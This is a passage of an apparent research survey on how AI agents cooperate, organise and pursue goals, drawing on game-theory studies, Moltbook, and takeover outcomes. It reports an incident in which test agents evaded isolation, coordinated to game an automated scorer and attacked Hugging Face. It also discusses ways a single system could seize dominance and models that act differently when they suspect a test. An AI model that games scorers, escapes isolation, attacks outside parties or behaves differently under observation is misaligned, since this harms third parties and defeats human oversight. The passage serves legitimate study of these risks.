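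Computing power, time, access and reliable checking remain scarce even when AI systems can be copied, so there is still plenty to compete over. Instances of one model may also work for different owners. If one instance negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, they have different instructions despite their identical parameters, and neither owner will want them to pool what they know. They still need a contract, rules about who may see what, and some way to settle disputes. AI systems will therefore still need institutions that divide resources and responsibility, though institutions that pass on skills are likely to matter less for them than for people.

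### The plural view

Evans and colleagues predict that billions of people will interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, and that these agents will also deal with one another. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect that an AI agent with a hard problem would split into copies, give each a part of the problem, and recombine the results.

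Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They think large populations of agents will need well-defined roles like those of judge, attorney and jury, which make a courtroom work whoever fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination. People would remain in these institutions alongside the agents.

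The historical argument is suggestive, but it may not apply to AI because developers can enlarge a model. Past leaps may have been social because nobody could enlarge a human brain, so groups had to become better organised instead.

### A society of thought

Evans and colleagues also rely on evidence from inside single models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models wrote out on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count how often the text resembled a conversation. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and then answer a question than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training. It was also 21 points more likely to switch perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. These comparisons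 adjust for the greater length of R1's reasoning.

The researchers then found a feature in the internal activity of a smaller model, distilled from R1, that is active when the model expresses surprise, as in "Oh!". When they amplified this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the text became more like a conversation. Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

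In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it wrote more questions and disagreements, although nobody had rewarded those. A model that first practiced on written dialogues scored about 38% after 40 steps of this training, compared with about 28% for one that first practiced on monologues solving the same problems.

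These results are good evidence that conversation-like reasoning can help a model find answers, but weaker evidence that the help comes from anything social. Amplifying a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only 4 points more than amplifying a random feature of another kind, so most of the 28-point gain depended on the feature for surprise. That feature may work mainly by making the model stop and reconsider. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models, but the interventions used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. The evidence for large models is a statistical association.

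Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the text represents a simulated group or one mind that imagines a group. For forecasting, it matters more that a single model produces all the voices. If models gain the benefits of discussion this way, they could depend less on other agents even though their reasoning is social in form, just as a person who can argue both sides of a question has less need of an opponent.

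### How much copies add to one another

Real groups of copies face a problem that human committees have to a lesser degree, which is that their members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n instances each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two errors have correlation ρ. Averaging the estimates is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With no correlation, 1,000 instances are worth 1,000 independent estimators. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about ten, and if ρ is 0.5, they are worth two.

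Discussion among copies of a model can improve their accuracy but also lead some copies to abandon correct answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debate among ten copies of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On one benchmark, a single copy was right 85% of the time, a vote among ten copies that had not communicated was right 86% of the time, and the copies were right 90% of the time after debating. But the debate used 14.6 times as many tokens as the single copy, and it reduced the share of problems that at least one copy solved from 93% to 91%, because some copies gave up correct answers to agree with the rest. When each copy reviewed its own work without seeing the others', that share rose to 94%.

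Mixing different models helps in some cases. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes debates in which some models corrected themselves as soon as others criticised their answers, while others defended a wrong answer for a while before giving in to the group. The largest models supplied most of the useful criticism, although one with only 3 billion parameters also worked out a correct answer. When asked for a famous quotation, the models failed to address one another's points, because there was nothing to reason about.

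Copies are therefore most useful when they can divide the work. A thousand instances can search a thousand documents at once, and it doesn't matter that they think alike. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and often specialise only superficially, through different instructions to the same model. They consider it an open question how much more a group of near-identical models can achieve.

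### A single dominant system

The main alternative to the plural view is Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, which here means one AI system with enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Takahashi defines this advantage more strictly, as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. He sets out four long-term outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
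| Upper bound | AI never works without human instructions | Autonomy proves impossible or too expensive |
| Ecosystem | Many systems depend on one another, and people can't switch them all off | Technical limits stop every system before it can dominate |
| Multipolar | Several powerful systems coexist | Domination is possible, but treaties or rivals prevent it |
| Singleton | One system dominates | One system overcomes the technical limits and escapes its rivals |

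Takahashi estimates that a singleton would need orders of magnitude more computing power than its rivals. It could get this lead by taking control of most of the world's computers, or by redesigning its own hardware too quickly for anyone to catch up. A small lead would not be enough unless the leader, perhaps by luck, turned it into a decisive one before the others closed the gap.

The growth rates in *From AGI to ASI* show how demanding this is. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for everyone, a developer six months ahead has about three times as much as its nearest rival, and a thousandfold advantage would require a three-year lead. But if the leader's systems speed up its research so much that its effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, while the rival's still grows tenfold, a six-month lead becomes a thousandfold advantage in two and a half years. The size of the leader's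 advantage therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research for one developer or for all of them. Takahashi starts by assuming that inventions spread after a certain time and that imbalances of power even out, which already makes a singleton less likely.

Takahashi also doubts that a system could win simply by making more copies of itself. Copies in different places have to exchange information to act together. When the connection between them fails, they must either wait and respond late or risk acting on different information. This would matter a great deal in a contest that lasts seconds, but copies would usually have time to wait in a struggle for economic or political control that lasts months. He accepts that enough time often removes the difficulty.

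### Many instances, one agent

A million copies of an AI system that carry out one company's plan may act as a single opponent to their rivals, so we can't tell whether the future is plural just by counting instances. Genewein and colleagues describe this case between one agent and many using the idea of a group agent, which they borrow from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group agent has its own beliefs and aims, which can differ from those of its members, and a fully automated corporation could be one.

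A group's conclusions can differ from its members'. For example, three instances have to decide whether to release a program, and their rule is to release it if and only if it is both secure and fast. One thinks it is secure and fast, another thinks it is secure but slow, and the third thinks it is fast but insecure. Two of the three think it is secure and two think it is fast, but two oppose releasing it. If the group follows the majority on every question, it breaks its own rule. To be consistent, it must sometimes reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, so it needs a decision procedure that does more than count their opinions.

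Copies with identical information would rarely disagree like this, which makes a group of copies easier to unify than a human company. Because they communicate quickly, they are also easier to direct centrally. But instances drift apart as they take on different tasks, and two owners can give the same model opposing aims. Forecasters should therefore judge whether a group is one agent by whether it has shared aims and a way to settle internal disagreements. Having the same parameters makes both more likely but doesn't guarantee either.

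Genewein and colleagues consider both large collectives of similar instances that cooperate extremely closely and markets of very diverse specialists. Either could be highly intelligent, but they differ in how many independent powers people would have to deal with. A world of a few large group agents could be much closer to Takahashi's multipolar outcome than to the city of minds that Evans and colleagues imagine.

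### Conventions that nobody planned

Instances can also coordinate without a central plan. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

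Even so, whole groups settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this happened by round 15. It took longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. To trace the cause, the researchers gave agents only two letters to choose from. In one set of tests, agents whose first choice matched their partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, and agents whose first choice didn't match switched 97.3% of the time. But by the third interaction, agents reacted differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter had produced matches, and over repeated interactions this small difference grew into a group preference. A developer who tested one instance at a time could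 therefore miss a bias that appears only in a group.

A large enough minority that always used the other letter could overturn an established convention. The minority had to be larger when the convention was a letter that groups tended to favour. Human groups behave similarly, and Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which the threshold was about 25%.

The experiment shows that model populations can produce conventions of their own, but no agent lost anything by agreeing on a letter, so it isn't evidence that they can produce rules that go against their members' interests. Repeated games with conflicting interests show that such rules are much harder to establish.

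### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, offered a less controlled test. Agents write posts, comment and vote, while people are meant to observe. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a report of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but far fewer agents took part. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports about 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12% were active during the period studied.

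Researchers disagree about how social the agents were. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting changes in what agents wrote and found "interaction without influence". Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, no lasting leaders emerged, and the community had no shared memory of who mattered. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Both could be partly right, because an agent that reads a forum before posting can imitate its style on each visit without changing in any lasting way. But their findings on whether agents respond to feedback still conflict, and neither study resolves this.

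Li and colleagues also found that the average content of a day's posts soon stopped changing, while individual posts remained very different. Averaging explains much of this pattern. Suppose each day has N posts from the same unchanging mix of topics, and two random posts have an average similarity s, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between the averages of two days is then roughly

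s / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s is 0.1, this is about 0.53 with 10 posts a day and above 0.999 with 10,000. Moltbook grew within days to tens of thousands of posts a day, so its average could have appeared to settle even if no agent influenced another. The stable average does suggest that the mix of topics wasn't drifting.

Resemblance to human sites can mislead for a similar reason. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, along with some unusual patterns. These regularities may come partly from the site's design, or from the human text that the models learned to imitate. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the interaction is either a thin imitation of human behaviour, without sustained exchange, or a form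 of social behaviour very different from ours. It is also unclear how many of the posts people wrote or directed themselves.

Ruan focuses more on what the agents lacked. He checked Moltbook and the agent software around it for 64 functions that he derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of viable societies, and found evidence of at most 19% of them. He also cites a study in which agents succeeded at only 6.7% of cooperative tasks. The low success rate is a weakness, but the missing functions are harder to interpret because Parsons wrote about human societies, and some of the functions, such as kinship, may have no use among systems that can copy themselves.

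### Cooperation without people

Agents with a shared goal have organised themselves much more effectively. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these then joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

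Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined the board. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originally came from the coordinator. Agents also developed shared signals, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, to manage the work.

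Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, in order to gain information for what they called the "collective". Some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so what looks like self-sacrifice may have put little at risk for them. They may also have expected to benefit from whatever the group discovered. It isn't clear from METR's investigation how far these reasons explain the agents' behaviour, because METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data left out a small fraction of the communication.

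The contrast with Moltbook suggests that a common goal matters more than the number of agents, but does not establish it, because the two groups of agents also ran on different models and did different work. The July incident is still strong evidence that AI systems can have a society of their own, with leaders, divided labour and shared rules, without anyone designing it for them. No person had a role in that society, and its members cooperated against an outside company. Evans and colleagues may be right that advanced AI will be social, but people would have to secure their own place in its institutions.

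The agents had formed a working group in less than four days, but they still depended on people for everything that kept them running. The group could not outlast the computing time that OpenAI had given them. Activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

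## Cooperation and moral rules

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a common goal, so they had little to gain by failing to cooperate. Cooperation is harder to explain when each side would do better by leaving the burden to the other. Some predictions that AI systems will cooperate even then depend on assuming both that thinking takes the systems substantial resources and that they usually deal with the same partners again.

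### One encounter or many

Suppose two agents can each give up 1 point to give the other 4. If both do, each ends up 3 points better off. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, and self-interested agents will both defect by giving nothing if it is one-shot, meaning that they will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened. A public goods game extends the problem to a group. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that each member can benefit from the shared return while contributing too little to it.

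Future dealings can make cooperation pay. Suppose that after each encounter there is a probability q of another, and that each agent cooperates until its partner defects, and never again after that. An agent that always cooperates can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − q), while one that defects straight away gets b once and nothing more. Cooperating is at least as good if

q ≥ c/b

If cooperating takes 1 unit from an agent and gives its partner 4, a 25% chance of another encounter is enough to sustain cooperation. If the partner gains only 1.25, the chance has to be 80%. Reputation has a similar effect when later partners hear how an agent treated earlier ones. However, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. An agent gains nothing by cooperating if everyone else defects, so mutual defection is also stable.

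An agent with unlimited computation would reach the same answer. The argument does require social dependence, because a partner's threat to stop cooperating matters only to an agent that wants something from that partner. An AI system that can get the same help from copies of itself has less to lose if a partner stops cooperating.

### Cooperating out of habit

People also cooperate in anonymous experiments with strangers they will never meet again. In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, Bear and Rand (2016) proposed a model that could explain this as a habit carried over from repeated dealings. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restated and extended the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*.

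In the basic version, a share p of encounters have future consequences and the rest are one-shot. An agent that acts on habit does the same thing in both. An agent that thinks learns which kind of encounter it is in, but thinking takes time and attention, in amounts that vary at random from one encounter to the next. An agent whose habit is to cooperate gains from thinking only when the encounter turns out to be one-shot, because it can then defect and save c. Its average gain from thinking is (1 − p)c, so it thinks whenever the time and attention required are worth less than that.

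If p is 0.6 and c is 1, the average gain is 0.4. If the effort of thinking is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent thinks in 40% of encounters and cooperates without checking in the other 60%. It therefore cooperates in 60% of one-shot encounters. If the effort never exceeds 0.1, the agent always thinks, and it cooperates in every repeated encounter but in no one-shot encounters.

The habit must also be beneficial on average. Among other habitual cooperators, it gains b − c in repeated encounters and loses c in one-shot ones, so p must be greater than c/b. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, more than a quarter of encounters must be repeated. A population of habitual defectors is also stable, but Bear and colleagues find that selection favours the cooperators once about 30% of encounters are repeated. The table shows how often agents cooperate in one-shot encounters under four combinations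 of assumptions.

| | Thinking costs from 0 to 1 | Thinking costs from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of encounters are repeated | 60% | 0% |
| 10% of encounters are repeated | 0% | 0% |

In this model, agents are generous to strangers only if they are both resource-constrained and used to repeated dealings. Anyone who expects AI systems to treat people well out of habit, even people they won't deal with again, therefore needs evidence that the systems will meet both conditions.

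All this assumes that thinking always gives the right answer. Bear and colleagues also consider agents that sometimes misjudge an encounter, for example because nobody can know whether the two will meet again. Suppose the agent judges correctly 90% of the time. Thinking then saves it slightly less in one-shot encounters, and in a tenth of the repeated encounters it thinks about, it defects by mistake and loses a profitable exchange. With a benefit of 4 and thinking costs from 0 to 1, their formula implies that the agent thinks in about 18% of encounters and cooperates in about 84% of one-shot ones. With a benefit of 8, the agent loses more from these mistakes than it saves, so it should always cooperate without thinking, even if thinking has no cost.

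Even a very fast AI system could have reason to cooperate by default if it can't tell which dealings will have consequences. More computation helps it work this out only if it already has the information it needs.

The model's main prediction is also sensitive to its assumptions. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) argues that the result depends on how the effort required for thinking is distributed, and that evolution can also produce agents that defect by habit and cooperate after deliberating. Such agents would cooperate more if thinking took less effort. The model also leaves out agents that care about their partner's welfare. These agents might cooperate in a one-shot encounter no matter how long they thought about it.

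### Do people cooperate more when hurried?

If people cooperate out of habit, they should cooperate more when they have no time to think. The psychologist David Rand and two colleagues reported this in 2012, from an anonymous four-person game in which people could contribute money to a common project. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand later pooled the results of many experiments. As the model predicts, encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 17.3% where cooperating could not serve a person's own interest, and made no significant difference where it could.

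The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 replications of the original experiment and found much less support for the theory. When the researchers counted only participants who kept to the time limits, as the 2012 study had, hurried people contributed 10.37 percentage points more than people who had to wait, compared with 15.31 points in the original. But Medical Xpress (2017) reports that time pressure had little or no effect when the analysis included all participants.

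Leaving out people who missed the deadline can make time pressure appear to increase contributions when it has no effect. If slow deciders tend to be less generous, removing them from the hurried group raises that group's average. The *Registered replication report* concludes that its results are consistent with such selection and with no causal effect of time pressure. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* reports the opposite of what the habit theory predicts.

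The evidence that people cooperate out of habit is therefore weak. Language models could still give generous first answers regardless of why people cooperate, because they learn from human text and from raters who tend to prefer considerate replies.

### Reasoning models in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether models become less cooperative when they reason. In the first experiment, GPT-4o plays a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a common pool. The pool is then doubled and divided equally among the four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from its own 100, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

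GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it was asked to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by roughly 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered the rate by 57.7%.

They then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five families, with 100 trials of each game. The table shows how many times each model cooperated. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the researchers switched extended thinking on and off in the same model.

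| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every model family, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude's choices hardly changed with reasoning, while Qwen stopped cooperating entirely. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. So reasoning doesn't lead every model to the same choice, and a model's training seems to matter at least as much.

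Li and Shirado also let models give up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 59%, but reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more often than the versions without reasoning. So reasoning affects cooperation more consistently than it affects norm enforcement.

In a further experiment, groups of four agents played the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals match each group's gains beyond the points it received at the start of each round, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o then contributed less too. In groups with two agents of each kind, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%, although o1 became slightly more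 cooperative.

These results resemble the Bear and Rand model's predictions, but the mechanism must be different. In the model, thinking reduces cooperation because it reveals that an encounter is one-shot. In these experiments, the models were told that future interaction was uncertain, so they could not have worked out that the encounter was one-shot. They also weren't told to earn as much as possible. In one example, GPT-4o itself made maximising self-interest the last of its five steps. It may have treated the game as a textbook problem whose correct answer is defection.

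In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback produces the generosity. They say the greed could come from reasoning techniques, which they trace partly to programs for playing poker, a game in which one player can win only what another loses. They did not test this explanation.

### What newer models do

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) in a repeated game. The models' choices depended at first on the partner's reputation and later mostly on its strategy. The partner's strategy accounted for about 84% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors in the experiment, and it affected these models more than non-reasoning ones. The emotions assigned to the partner had no significant overall effect.

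The models also played a harmony game, in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does. The reasoning models always cooperated, but the non-reasoning models did not, which suggests they may not have fully understood the game. This casts doubt on how generous they are, because a model that doesn't understand the payoffs may cooperate without meaning to give anything up.

The newer results qualify the idea that reasoning makes models greedy. A model that responds to how its partner behaves can sustain cooperation with a reliable partner, a strategy recommended in the theory of repeated games. But the newer experiment used different models and games from Li and Shirado's, so it can't show that reasoning models have become more cooperative since o1.

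Other studies support the more pessimistic reading. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that cooperation based on repeated play weakens when the players are different models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different developers and generations play competitive games in increasingly similar ways but still differ in how much they cooperate. Forecasters therefore can't assume that one model's behaviour in such games will carry over to another model.

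A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a game a model could see. In a trust game, Llama 4 Scout, without explicit reasoning, cooperated 54% of the time when it saw one past round but only about 7% when it saw 40. The effect depended heavily on the model and the game. In a public goods game, Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost every time, however many rounds it saw. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, makes the problem worse.

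This could be partly because a long record contains more to retaliate against. If two agents follow the unforgiving strategy described earlier, and each defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that they are still cooperating after 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. People who forget old offences avoid some of these breakdowns. An AI system with a perfect memory would have to choose to forgive, which it could do if its training encouraged it.

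A few reliable cooperators may also be enough to keep a larger group cooperating. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe mathematical models in which a small share of agents stabilises cooperation by always cooperating. They also cite an experiment in which steadfast cooperators stabilised cooperation among more self-interested people. GPT-4o couldn't do this in Li and Shirado's mixed groups, because it stopped cooperating when others didn't cooperate. Han and colleagues warn that the mathematical models usually treat artificial agents as independent, while real agents may act together for the companies that own them.

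### Moral rules as approximate agreements

People also follow moral rules, such as keeping promises and leaving other people's property alone, without working out the consequences each time. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, explain these rules as shortcuts. They start from contractualism, the view that people should act according to agreements that everyone affected would accept under fair conditions. Negotiating such an agreement for every decision would take too long, so people use quicker methods that usually lead to a similar result.

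One way to measure how good an agreement x would be is to multiply the gains of everyone affected:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δu is how much better off one party would be with an agreement than without one. An arrangement that gives two people gains of 4 each scores 16, while one that gives them 9 and 1 scores only 9, although the total gain is larger. If anyone gains nothing, the score is zero. An ideal negotiator would choose the arrangement with the highest score. An agent with limited resources instead chooses the decision method with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses, as in other resource-rational choices.

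Bringing everyone together to negotiate takes the most effort. An agent can also simulate the negotiation, which Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining, or ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The easiest method is to apply a rule that earlier negotiations or simulations produced. If the rule fits the situation badly, the agent can return to a method that takes more effort. For example, a town might ban noise after 10 p.m., but if all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party, enforcing the ban would defeat its purpose.

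A technical problem with the formula is that its result can depend on the units used. If we halved the unit for measuring both gains and costs, the score for two people would quadruple while the cost would only double. The agent might then choose a higher-cost method even though nothing real had changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of making the idea precise, so the idea could still hold without it.

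In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues looked for this kind of choice in 200 people. Some participants read about a doctor with a queue of patients, and others about a man whom a stranger offers money to paint his neighbours' doors blue. Participants rated treating the first patient in line as less acceptable when the patients' symptoms were worse (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6). They rated accepting the stranger's offer as more acceptable when it was $5 million instead of $50,000 (5.3, compared with 4.4).

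These shifts fit the theory, but higher stakes also change what careful thought would recommend. The neighbours are more likely to agree to blue doors for a share of $5 million, so someone who thought equally hard about both offers might still approve more of the larger one. Wu and colleagues measured people's judgements but not the effort behind them. They also tested three language models from around 2023 and found mixed evidence for the same pattern.

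The March 2026 version of Levine and colleagues' paper reports experiments on AI models. The researchers developed their prompts on 130 cases, then wrote 240 more about decisions an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, the rule and a simulated negotiation led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it normally protects.

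Researchers gave four models different instructions and counted the tokens each model wrote. When told to apply rules, the models wrote little and did very well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but wrote the most. When told to choose a method first, they mostly used rules for easy cases and simulated negotiations more often for hard ones, which saved tokens with a smaller loss of accuracy. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from this instruction. Models asked only for a verdict used very few tokens and were reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases.

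The accuracy figures are less informative than they look because the researchers wrote the cases and defined the right answer in hard cases as the one a simulated negotiation would give. Models told to simulate a negotiation were therefore using the procedure that defined the right answer. The experiment shows that instructions can make a model choose between a method that uses little computation and one that uses more, but it does not show that the second is morally better. Levine and colleagues call for a wider range of cases and a better test of whether the extra computation caused the higher accuracy.

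Critics have also questioned the theory behind the experiments. One objection is that other moral theories can explain the same shortcuts, since someone who wants the best total outcome also has too little time to calculate it and needs rules. Levine and colleagues accept that their method could serve other moral aims. Another objection is that the theory leaves out institutions, which store the results of past negotiations and can become rigid when conditions change.

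A more serious problem for forecasting is that the theory measures each party's gain from an agreement against what it would have without one. An AI system that can get what it wants without people gains little or nothing by bargaining with them. If the system is self-interested, the theory therefore gives it little or no reason to follow the rules, even if it could calculate a fair agreement perfectly.

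### Would an AI system with more computation drop the rules?

If moral rules are shortcuts, a system with enough computation would probably have no use for some of them. "First come, first served" spares a receptionist from comparing every patient's condition, but an AI system could quickly compare them all and prioritize the most urgent. Dropping the rule could bring its decisions closer to what the patients would agree to.

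But many rules also protect against errors that more computation won't prevent. Suppose an AI agent comes across 1,000 protected files, and the owners of 50 would be happy for it to open them. The agent judges correctly 95% of the time whether an owner would agree. It will rightly open about 48 files, and wrongly open about 48 of the other 950. Half of its exceptions are violations, even with very good judgement and unlimited computation. It would often do better to obey the rule or ask the owner, because simulating a person more carefully doesn't reveal preferences the agent has no information about. This problem doesn't show up in the experiments by Levine and colleagues because half of their test cases were genuine exceptions, which are probably much rarer in practice.

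Rules also make an agent predictable to others. Suppose a customer pays an AI supplier 100 in advance for goods worth 120 to the customer, and loses the money if the supplier doesn't deliver. The deal is worthwhile on average only if the supplier delivers more than 83% of the time. A supplier that breaks one promise in five will lose the customer, even if each broken promise does more good than harm overall, because the customer can check whether the goods arrived but can't check the supplier's calculation about everyone's welfare. So even a system with unlimited computation has a reason to keep simple promises, as long as it needs the trust of people whose computation is limited. AI systems that could inspect one another's reasoning might use far more complicated rules among themselves.

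Predictability gives an AI system no reason to follow a rule when nobody would notice a breach or when it doesn't need the other party's trust. It would then follow the rule only if it valued doing so for its own sake, as many people value honesty. Training could produce such a value, since having more computation doesn't force a system to treat its rules as mere tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued to cooperate when it reasoned, which is consistent with this, but it may instead have learned to give cooperative answers in situations that look like experiments.

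Reading a model's reasoning may not settle which it is. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compared models' behaviour with the reasons they gave, and found that the reasons often didn't reflect differences in behaviour. Researchers could read the full reasoning of one model, GLM 5.3, and it quite often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The paper therefore recommends inferring a model's preferences from its choices as well. But a model may also choose differently when it suspects a test, so the most informative choices would be those it makes when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

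## Consistency of goals and the pursuit of resources

Researchers can infer what a model wants from its choices only if those choices are consistent. Many writers on AI risk expect a capable system to choose consistently, because inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage. They also expect such a system to seek money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal. Limited computation makes consistency harder, but it can strengthen the pursuit of resources.

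### The argument for consistent preferences

Suppose an agent would rather live in Rome than in Paris, in Madrid than in Rome, and in Paris than in Madrid, and will pay $100 to move to a city it prefers. If it starts in Paris, someone can sell it a move to Rome, then one to Madrid, then one back to Paris. The agent ends up back in Paris, $300 poorer and willing to buy the same moves again, a situation economists call a money pump.

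In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that avoid such traps. Their agent can compare any two options, and its preferences never run in a circle. Mixing two options with the same third option in a lottery doesn't reverse its preference between them, and no outcome is so good or bad that it outweighs every difference in probability. Such an agent always chooses as if it were maximising

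Σ p(x) · u(x)

where p(x) is the chance of outcome x and u(x) is a fixed number for how much the agent values it. The classical argument adds that a capable agent would notice what it loses by breaking these conditions, and would therefore come to act as if it had one consistent set of preferences.

The theorem does not specify what the agent values, so even the agent in the example could count as consistent if it likes moving house. The argument yields predictions only if we also assume that the agent cares about lasting results, such as where it lives and how much money it has.

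Limited computation also makes consistency difficult, because an agent can't check all its choices against each other and some may conflict without its noticing. For example, an AI system in charge of a road-safety budget might spend $5 million to prevent one death at a junction but refuse to spend $500,000 to prevent one on a motorway. Choosing the motorway instead would save as many lives and leave $4.5 million. The system can avoid this mistake by applying the same limit on spending per death prevented to every project. But that is much harder when projects affect one another, as when a new bypass takes traffic away from the junction. A hundred such projects allow about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many for any computer to check one by one.

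The usual reply is that more capable agents have more reason to remove inconsistencies that cause losses. Suppose an inconsistency loses $2 each time it matters, and finding and correcting it costs $1,000 in computation. The correction pays for itself after 500 occasions. A person might not face that many in a lifetime, but a million instances of one model could face them within a day, and a correction to their shared parameters would help them all. Rivals looking for weaknesses to exploit would increase the loss. We should therefore expect the most consistency where a system makes similar choices very often or where someone profits from its mistakes, as in financial trading.

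This doesn't show that a system will become consistent overall. Each new ability brings new choices that may conflict with old ones, and correcting a conflict that rarely matters would waste computation.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether the mistakes of current models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave each model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

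error = bias² + variance

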